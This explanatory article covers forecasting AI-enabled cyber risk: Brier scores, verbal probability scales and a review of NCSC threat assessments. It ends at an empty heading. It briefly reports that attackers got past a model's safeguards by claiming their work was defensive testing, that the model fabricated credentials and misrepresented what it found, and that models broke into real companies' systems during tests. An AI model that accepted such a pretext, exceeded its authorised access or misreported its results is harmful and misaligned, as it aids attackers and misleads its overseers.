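# Forecasting near-term cyber risk from frontier AI over three months and one year

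## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast good

Forecasting near-term cyber risk from frontier AI means estimating how likely AI is to contribute to particular computer attacks, or to particular kinds of damage, within a stated period, usually a few months or a year. Governments publish such estimates in threat assessments, mostly in words. Expert panels and forecasting platforms, which collect answers to dated questions, publish percentages. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,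 warns cyber chief*). Neither warning included a number or an end date, so both are hard to check afterwards.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models as new ones appear. These models matter for security largely because they can discover vulnerabilities in software products, the first skill listed in NCSC New Zealand's guidance for managers and network defenders, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026).

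A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner never allowed, such as reading private files or running their own code. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. Most publicly disclosed flaws receive an entry, called a CVE, in an international catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A known vulnerability, or "n-day", is already public, and the software's maker has usually released a fix, called a patch. It stays dangerous on every machine without the patch.

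A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to count zero-days for Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Other writers use the word only for flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them, so counts of zero-days can differ. Ransomware, as Britain's Department for Education defines it for schools, is malicious software that locks access to files or systems and demands payment for release.

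Finding a zero-day takes original research, while exploiting a known vulnerability mostly requires acting before targets install the patch. An attacker can compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program, infer the flaw from what changed, and write an exploit for machines still running the old version. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google's researchers think it is possible that attackers find AI more useful for this work than for discovering zero-days.

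### Capability, attempt and harm

A forecast about AI and cyber attacks can be about what models can do (capability), what attackers try to do with them (attempt), or what damage results (harm). The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models, reports in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that AI agents are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. This is a statement about capability, but people often read such statements as forecasts of harm.

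AI capabilities can advance much faster than attackers' attempts to use them. By July 2026, AI systems were finding real vulnerabilities in real products, but attackers had exploited only about 1% of them, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A correct forecast of the surge in discoveries would have been little help in predicting the number of attacks.

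*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) offers an explanation for such gaps. Risk assessment in engineering has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A test of a model's capabilities identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. Attackers' use of a capability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims at once, removes their need for expertise, or helps them get past defences.

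Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or installing malware. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away free web domains. If that closure affected the totals more than ChatGPT did, the difficulty of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write clumsy messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. On that view, tests of the persuasiveness of AI-written emails measure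 the wrong thing.

These figures are from 2023, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that adoption might be slow. Later evidence gives this explanation some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, says that AI developers increasingly report attackers, some linked to states, using their models in operations.

An attempted attack can fail. In May 2026 Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The group planned to use it widely, but Google said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool, and that the criminals' mistakes in implementing it probably hindered them. The tool's maker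 has since patched the flaw. This case counts towards a forecast of attempted attacks, but not towards a forecast of service outages.

Attacks can also cause harm without any sign that the attackers used AI. In early 2026 an autonomous AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within seven days. Together, the groups stole data, raised their access privileges and installed more malware. Google's researchers say that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit critical bugs, but Greig reports no evidence that the attackers in this case did so. A forecast that attackers would exploit newly disclosed flaws within a week would have been correct here, but it would not have shown whether the attackers had AI or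 how capable it was.

The relation between the three can be put as a product. For harm that comes about only through attackers using some AI capability:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(attempt, given the capability) × P(harm, given an attempt)

With invented probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the product is 4%. A reader who mistook the 80% chance that models have the capability for the risk of harm would overstate that risk twentyfold. If models improved until the capability was certain, the risk would rise only to 5%, whereas doubling attackers' success rate would raise it to 8%.

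How closely the factors are linked in practice is disputed, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, or about 17.6 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, citing research from the same company. However, British officials told reporters in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in vulnerabilities that vendors were finding. Both accounts can be true, since exploitation may be rising from a low level while discovery rises faster. None of these figures isolates AI's contribution.

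Capability is hard to measure. The National Academies' rapid expert consultation, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), found no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, though its panel still expected attackers to have the near-term advantage. Tests can also understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which outside groups gave a model better tools and instructions and found more cyber skill than pre-release testing had. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that test results remain hard to map to harms because real tasks have unclear goals and messy environments that tests struggle to reproduce. Harm is what matters to anyone deciding how to respond to the risk, which is why *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a SaferAI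 technical report, argues that risk assessment should not stop at capabilities.

### Who needs which horizon

Three-month forecasts are useful to people who can act within three months. Security teams can use them to decide which patches to install first and how many people to have on duty. AI developers can use them to decide whether to release a new model now, to whom, and with what safeguards. The National Academies' experts think controlling access to leading models could give defenders some extra time, but whether a delay of weeks is justified depends on what is likely to happen in those weeks.

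One-year forecasts serve slower decisions. Organisations set budgets annually, and many insurance policies run for a year at a price fixed in advance. Governments plan on a similar or longer cycle: the NCSC's November report came with £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Regulators also need a view of the year ahead. In 2026 the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury asking firms to consider automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. SaferAI's researchers would like regulators to set limits in terms of expected harm, which would require numerical forecasts.

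One existing forecast serves both groups. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, predicts how many CVEs will appear each year. Its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. FIRST wants organisations to use the forecast to check whether they have enough staff and capacity, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also promised quarterly updates, and in June it raised its figure to about 66,000 and advised organisations on rethinking security budgets, as SecurityBrief US reported. By September, about three months later, the year's total had already passed 67,000. Experts were projecting 96,000 by the end of December, which was above the June figure but still within the much wider interval from the start of the year. All of these numbers count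 disclosed vulnerabilities, so a team that reads them as a forecast of attacks will plan for the wrong thing.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely someone thinks an event is. If a forecaster gives an event a 4% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been careless, or the estimate may have been sound and this was the one time in 25 that such an event occurs. Because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong, judging forecasters takes many forecasts.

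Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One checks it by counting how many of the events forecast at 10% occurred, which for a well-calibrated forecaster is about one in ten, and doing the same for 30%, 70% and so on. A forecaster who knows that 4% of the events in question happen, and answers 4% every time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous month from a quiet one. A good forecaster also has what van Gelder (2015), in *Brier score composition a mini tutorial*, calls resolution, which means giving different probabilities when the circumstances differ.

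The usual single measure of accuracy rewards both qualities. The meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and that outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

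Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

A forecast of 4% scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016 if the event does not happen and (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216 if it does, a penalty nearly 600 times as large. If a forecaster answers 4% to a hundred questions and four of the events happen, the average score is (96 × 0.0016 + 4 × 0.9216) / 100 = 0.0384. Answering 10% every time would have averaged 0.0420, and answering 0% every time 0.0400, so the forecast that matched the true frequency had the lowest, and so best, average. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and the psychologist Yates notes that such rules are thought to discourage hedging.

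The same arithmetic shows the effect of resolution. Suppose a forecaster judges twenty of the hundred questions to be risky, gives those 20% and the other eighty 0%, and all four events fall among the twenty. This forecaster is as well calibrated as the one who said 4% throughout, and scores 0.0320.

Brier scores differ little between good and bad forecasts of rare events. If four of a hundred possible events happen, a forecaster who says "never" every time scores only 0.0016 worse on average than one who correctly says 4%, but gives no warning of four events that may have been very expensive. A low score on rare events is also easy to get, so a Brier score means little without other forecasters' scores on the same questions for comparison.

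### An illustrative question

The following question, invented as an illustration, concerns harm:

*Will an attack publicly attributed to attackers' substantial use of AI interrupt an essential service in the UK or US for at least 24 hours?*

It has two horizons: January to March 2027, and the whole of 2027.

Many events that would make headlines would not count as a yes. A model that breaks into a simulated power company shows only capability, and a gang that uses AI to attack a real hospital trust but gets no further than the email server has made only an attempt. The theft of a million patient records does serious harm, but the answer would still be no if the wards kept running or the service was back after twenty hours.

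In its November report, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The official UK probability yardstick gives that phrase a numerical range, but the probability cannot simply carry over to the question here. The judgement concerns use in an attack, so it could prove correct even if no service went down. It also covers only one country and runs past the end of 2027.

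The words "publicly attributed" make the question answerable, but the answer may undercount such attacks. Attackers may use AI without anyone finding out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution. The answer could also change if victims and governments became more or less willing to name AI as a cause, even if the attacks stayed the same. "Substantial" is even harder to judge, because people disagree about how much of the work AI must do.

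The probability for the year can never be lower than the probability for the first quarter, because an attack in February 2027 would settle both questions as yes, while one in October would settle only the question about the year. How much higher it is depends on how often such attacks occur and whether the rate is changing, so it need not be four times as high.

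## Probability words and the numbers behind them

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) calls an increase in criminal use of AI by 2027 "highly likely", which officially means a probability of about 80% to 90%. British government analysts take such phrases from a table called the probability yardstick. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (24 March 2025). American analysts have a similar table in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that sets rules for all US intelligence agencies.

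| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
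| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

### The two official scales

On the probability yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely to happen than not, though most people would not guess this from the phrase. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment used it for the chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed as they were.

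The American table doesn't include the British term "realistic possibility". An event with a 42% chance is therefore a "realistic possibility" under the British table but "unlikely" under the American one, where "unlikely" covers 25 percentage points rather than about ten. A joint Five Eyes warning that called an attack "unlikely" would therefore be ambiguous without a note on which table it used.

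The British scale also has gaps. Six ranges, such as 5% to 10% and 50% to 55%, have no term, and together they cover 30 points out of 100. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* (2023) says the gaps are there because a continuous scale would create a false impression of accuracy. If one term stopped at 20% and the next began at 21%, analysts would appear able to tell those two probabilities apart. But an analyst who believes the probability is 7%, or exactly 50%, has to use a neighbouring term. The American ranges have no gaps, but they share their end points, so a 20% chance can be "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

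The Ministry of Defence says that its intelligence branch developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s and that analysts across the British government now use an updated version. The ministry does not say when it was updated.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The idea of tying probability words to numbers goes back to an American misunderstanding in the Cold War. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US assessment, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, described the misunderstanding in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to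 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what probability they had meant by the sentence they agreed on. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, and Kent wondered whether the board had disagreed in the same way over the 28 earlier estimates.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions. The final version had five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never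 to strengthen it with an adjective. The British yardstick's term "realistic possibility" breaks that rule but, unlike "serious possibility", it has a definition.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". Kent conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss an exact meaning however carefully he wrote. He gave up trying to establish an agreed vocabulary.

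Vague wording can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

### How readers understand the words

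The largest body of experiments concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences based on an IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and best figure they thought the authors had in mind. Access to a table of definitions made little difference. Only 3.1% of those who saw no table gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6.0% of those who could look at it at any time. The test is demanding, since a lower limit of 88% counts as a failure, and about two thirds of each group gave ranges that were partly right.

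Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses across 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the probabilities in the statements to be closer to 50% than the scientists meant. The vast majority understood "very likely" as around 70%, according to Budescu's university, Fordham. Half the participants saw the numerical range printed next to the word, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of people whose interpretation matched the official one. It also made interpretations more similar across languages.

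The IPCC's definitions may have caused some of the trouble, because its "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes everything that is "very likely". The American intelligence terms don't overlap in this way. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats, and the researchers measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official range.

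Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure gave people lower scores for being precise. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% was entirely inside the official range of 55–80% but scored only 60%, because their range covered 15 of its 25 points. Mandel and Irwin recalculated the results using the share of each reader's own range that fell inside the official one.

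| What participants saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate inside official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure changes how bad the confusion looks, but under all three measures only printing the numbers in brackets helped much. The main reason is that people rarely looked the numbers up. Fewer than half of those with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. The NCSC's assessments show the yardstick once, near the start, and then use the words alone, which is closer to the formats that helped less. Even when the range was printed in brackets, almost a fifth of people's best estimates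 fell outside it.

Readers' best estimates also varied more for the negative terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. Forecasts of severe cyber attacks tend to use these negative terms. Neither Wintle and colleagues nor Budescu's climate surveys tested "realistic possibility", so their figures don't show how the public understands it.

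Another remedy is to fit the definitions to the way people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For climate science, they took ranges from American usage and checked them against answers from Australian and British readers. About 40% of the answers matched, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. For intelligence analysis, they studied a small group of Canadian analysts and found that what the analysts meant by the terms did not match the official definitions. Wintle and colleagues found a better match among the general public, at least when people saw the American terms outside any sentence.

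The UK government says it also chose its terms to fit an average reader's understanding. But if everyday usage sets the ranges, the extreme terms cover less extreme probabilities. Wintle and colleagues point out that this makes very rare events awkward to describe, and suggest reserving some words for ranges as narrow as 0–1%.

### The dispute over numbers

Officials use words, even though numbers are clearer, because they worry that numbers look too precise. The UK government argues that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so readers would take a figure such as 55% to be more exact than it is. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* gives this worry some support, noting that people may treat precision as a sign of expertise unless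 it seems unwarranted. A "12% chance" of an AI-enabled power cut may sound calculated even if several analysts reached it by comparing hunches.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding forecasts makes them less accurate, which it should not do if the fine detail is only noise. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal range it fell into, so 83% became 87.5%, the midpoint of the American "very likely" range. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

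Rounding to the seven American terms made scores 0.7% worse on average. For superforecasters, the 2% of participants with the best results each year, the average loss was 6.1%. Coarser scales made scores much worse, with an average loss of 11.8% for three equal steps and 31.4% for two, roughly "we think so" and "we think not".

These results give some support to using words. A loss of 0.7% would raise the study's average Brier score only from 0.153 to 0.154, and for 58% of the questions, seven equal steps or fewer captured all the precision that the researchers could detect. But Friedman and colleagues chose methods that would, if anything, understate the value of precision, and they still found a consistent loss. The loss was largest for the best forecasters, whose estimates a decision-maker would most want intact. The average superforecaster could use about eleven steps. The ability to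 use finer steps was associated with practice and with an hour's training in probability, while education and numeracy made little difference.

The average forecast in the study came 76 days before its question closed, so the result applies more directly to a three-month horizon than to a year. The participants were volunteers answering questions about world politics. They gave their forecasts as numbers rather than words, and the rounding took place afterwards.

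That last point probably makes words look better than they are, because the calculation assumes that readers recover the midpoint of each range. Misinterpretation is a bigger problem than rounding. If the true probability is p and the reader believes q, the reader's expected Brier score is worse than the best attainable by (p − q)². When an analyst correctly believes 95% and writes "very likely", a reader who takes this to mean the midpoint of 87.5% has an expected score that is worse by (0.95 − 0.875)² = 0.0056. Rounding has its largest effect here because 95% is at the edge of the range. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 70%, as most did in the climate survey, has an expected score that is worse by (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, or eleven times as much.

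Some practitioners want fewer categories. A former American analyst proposes four broad bands in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which a "tiny percentage" used the official framework, and sitting through debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Four bands would probably reduce accuracy, as three did in Friedman's data. But a finer scale doesn't improve accuracy if analysts ignore it, so the neglect is a serious problem if the analyst's experience is typical.

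Budescu recommends a compromise in which authors always print a range beside the word and can narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". A Canadian intelligence unit tried something similar from 2004 to 2011, adding scores out of ten to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first and disliked percentages most because they looked scientific. Staff got used to the numbers, and the unit's head thought people paid more attention to the judgements as a result. A printed range also partly answers the objection about false precision, because it shows how precise the authors think their estimate is.

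### Confidence is a separate rating

British analysts add an analytic confidence rating of high, moderate or low because a probability range does not show the quality of the evidence. Under the UK government's method, the rating depends on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. It also helps readers judge how easily the estimate might change.

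Two forecasts can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. A normal coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a forecaster can say so with high confidence. If a magician's coin is weighted but nobody knows which way, the estimate for the first toss is also 50%, but confidence is low, and the estimate should rise sharply after five heads in a row. Forecasts about frontier AI are often more like the magician's coin, because a single new model can change the estimate. The NCSC's public assessments of AI from January 2024 and May 2025 nevertheless give no confidence ratings with their judgements.

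Readers and analysts easily mistake confidence for probability. Friedman and colleagues describe the January 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". None of the key judgements contained a term from the official probability scale. A reader would naturally conclude that the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable, though strictly the agency had said only that its basis for the judgement was weaker. Used this way, confidence levels become a three-step probability scale, the kind that reduced accuracy by 11.8%.

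The American directive now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The rule did not end the confusion, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that the US government released in 2024. Agencies still defined confidence differently, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also argues that the two ratings cannot be fully independent, because largely the same factors determine both. An analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but not with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, since near-certainty needs strong evidence.

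Analysts who call an attack a "remote chance" are saying that it will almost certainly not happen. If they have low confidence in that judgment, readers should ask what it is based on. A long record showing that similar attacks are rare would justify it, but a lack of reports alone would not.

### The middle and the bottom of the scale

Some forecasts are hard to check even when everyone agrees what they mean. If an analyst says "realistic possibility" and means 45%, the Brier score is (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 if the event happens and (0.45 − 0)² = 0.20 if it doesn't. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way, so one outcome is very little evidence of the forecast's quality.

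Comparing two forecasters on one question is weak evidence of which is better. Suppose one calls an event a "realistic possibility" and means 45%, while the other calls it "unlikely" and means 30%. The second forecaster scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, where lower is better. Even if the true probability is 45%, the second forecaster will get the better score 55% of the time, whenever the event doesn't happen. An agency that has made only a few "realistic possibility" judgements therefore has almost no track record on them.

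The bottom of the scale has a different problem, which is more serious for planning. "Remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, so it can mean 0.1% or 4%. If those are the yearly chances of an attack that would cost £5 billion, the expected losses are £5 million and £200 million a year. A government might reasonably ignore the smaller risk and spend heavily to reduce the larger one, but its analysts would call both a "remote chance". The American scale is no better, since its lowest range starts at 1% and excludes 0.1%. The IPCC has a separate term for probabilities below 1%, "exceptionally unlikely", but that term still covers both 0.1% and 0.9%.

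Brier scores will not reveal the error either, because a forecaster who says 4% when the true probability is 0.1% does worse by only (0.04 − 0.001)² = 0.0015 on average. Readers' interpretations of such words add to the problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports that, across several health studies, people took "rare" to mean a risk of about 10% on average, twice the upper limit of "remote chance".

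There is a strong case for giving a number for rare and very damaging attacks, but only if the forecaster can tell small probabilities apart. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above 86%, and rounded each group to a single value. Superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average. Across all participants, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median improved slightly because rounding pulled some overconfident forecasts back from 0% and 100%. An untested forecaster's "0.1%" may therefore be no more informative than "remote chance".

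## Published threat assessments and how their judgements have fared

Some official forecasts of how AI will affect cyber attacks are now old enough to check. The NCSC has published three assessments, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026. No judgement whose forecast period is over has clearly proved wrong, but several were worded so loosely that they could hardly have done so. The forecast periods for the boldest judgements have not ended yet.

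### The assessment of January 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency expected attackers to get better at what they already did, especially reconnaissance (researching a target before an attack) and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). It thought easier access for novices would "likely" add to the ransomware threat. It also judged that more sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to remain limited to groups with expertise, money and good training data, and that "more advanced uses" were "unlikely" before 2025.

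The analysts also tabulated how much three groups of attackers would gain at each stage of an attack. Novices would get a "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and similar tricks, while nobody would get more than a "minimal uplift" in moving from one machine to others inside a network. The analysts did not define the four levels of this scale, and they ranked plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift", which few readers would guess. The table also conflicts with the text. It gives novices a moderate uplift in making malware and exploits, but the analysts wrote later that any gain in this area would "highly likely" be restricted to attackers who were already capable.

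The NCSC made all of these judgements conditional on "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. This condition ruled out very little, because a model that was excellent only at finding software flaws would probably not have met the definition. Security agencies were worried about that kind of progress in 2026.

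The judgement on advanced uses looks right. The period it covered ended on 31 December 2024, and the best-known public cases came later. Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run largely by AI in September 2025, and in May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. But this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. An event with a probability of about 30% fails to happen about seven times in ten. A state that had used AI in an advanced way would also have tried to hide it. And the NCSC never defined "advanced", giving only the generation of advanced malware as an example.

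The time limits are also confusing. The assessment's subtitle refers to "the next two years", which ended in January 2026, but individual judgements use "before 2025", "to 2025", "over the next eighteen months" or "to 2025 and beyond". Anthropic's case would count as evidence against the judgement on sophisticated attacks if "to 2025" includes the whole of that year, but not if it ends at the start of the year.

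Some of the reasoning has proved less accurate than the judgements. The NCSC argued that training AI on good data would remain "crucial" to using it effectively in cyber operations, and that malware that could evade detection would require a model trained on high-quality exploit data. But the attackers in Anthropic's case used an ordinary commercial model. The analysts may have correctly judged the timing of advanced attacks while misunderstanding what was limiting them. If so, their record on timing is a poor guide to the next forecast.

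The headline judgement, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to test. In a release for Richard Horne's first major speech as its head, in late 2024, the NCSC said criminals were already using AI to do this, but nobody has a reliable count of attacks that AI made possible or worse. The analysts wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. This test is circular, because a rise with some other cause, such as a new war or cheaper ransomware kits, would also confirm the forecast.

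### May 2025 and the automated attack

In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering. Sixteen months later it judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. The new assessment dropped the uplift table and added a discussion of attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads.

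The analysts also dropped the assumption of no breakthrough, writing instead that "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, here of an advance they had not foreseen. That is unusually frank for the front of a forecast, but they didn't say which of their judgements such a surprise would overturn, whereas readers of the first assessment could at least tell when to stop relying on it.

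The NCSC made seven key judgements in 2025 and called five of them "almost certain". Its most testable prediction, made in the body of the text rather than in the key judgements, was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". The analysts expected that skilled people would need to stay involved and that attackers would keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack.

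Six months later, in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the campaign mentioned above. A group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards partly by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also sometimes made up login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, which Anthropic called an obstacle to full automation.

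Taken literally, the NCSC's judgement was correct. The campaign was not fully automated, since people chose the targets and approved the important steps, and skilled attackers stayed involved. Whether it was "advanced" is also debatable, because the group relied mostly on common, freely available hacking tools. But the campaign went well beyond automating parts of an attack, and it would have surprised a reader who had been reassured by the 2025 assessment.

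The 80–90% figure doesn't settle much because it measures a share of the work, and a handful of human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps. Anthropic also published few technical traces that other researchers could use to check its account. If the NCSC had forecast a more specific event, such as an intrusion into a real organisation in which AI carried out at least 80% of the steps, this case would probably have counted. The probability its analysts would have given that event is unknown, and it may have been well above the 25–35% that "unlikely" stands for.

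Later cases do not change how the judgement has fared. In the zero-day case of May 2026, AI helped to develop the exploit, but a criminal group planned to carry out the attack. Models have since completed whole attacks on simulated networks, but this shows only that they have the capability. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Those incidents come closer to full automation than the espionage campaign did, but no hostile group was behind them, and the NCSC's judgement was about threat actors.

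The forecast's end date is unclear. If "to 2027" means up to the start of that year, the forecast period ends in December 2026 and the judgement will probably hold. If it includes 2027, a single well-documented case could disprove the judgement during that extra year, when attackers will have much better models than the analysts had seen in May 2025.

One of the "almost certain" judgements is close to testable because it concerns an interval that researchers can measure. The NCSC noted that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had "shrunk to days", and judged that AI would reduce it further. One group took four days to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw in early 2026, which fits the starting point of "days", but a single case can't show a further fall. For a proper test, the NCSC would have needed to name a dataset and a baseline figure.

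### The judgements to 2028

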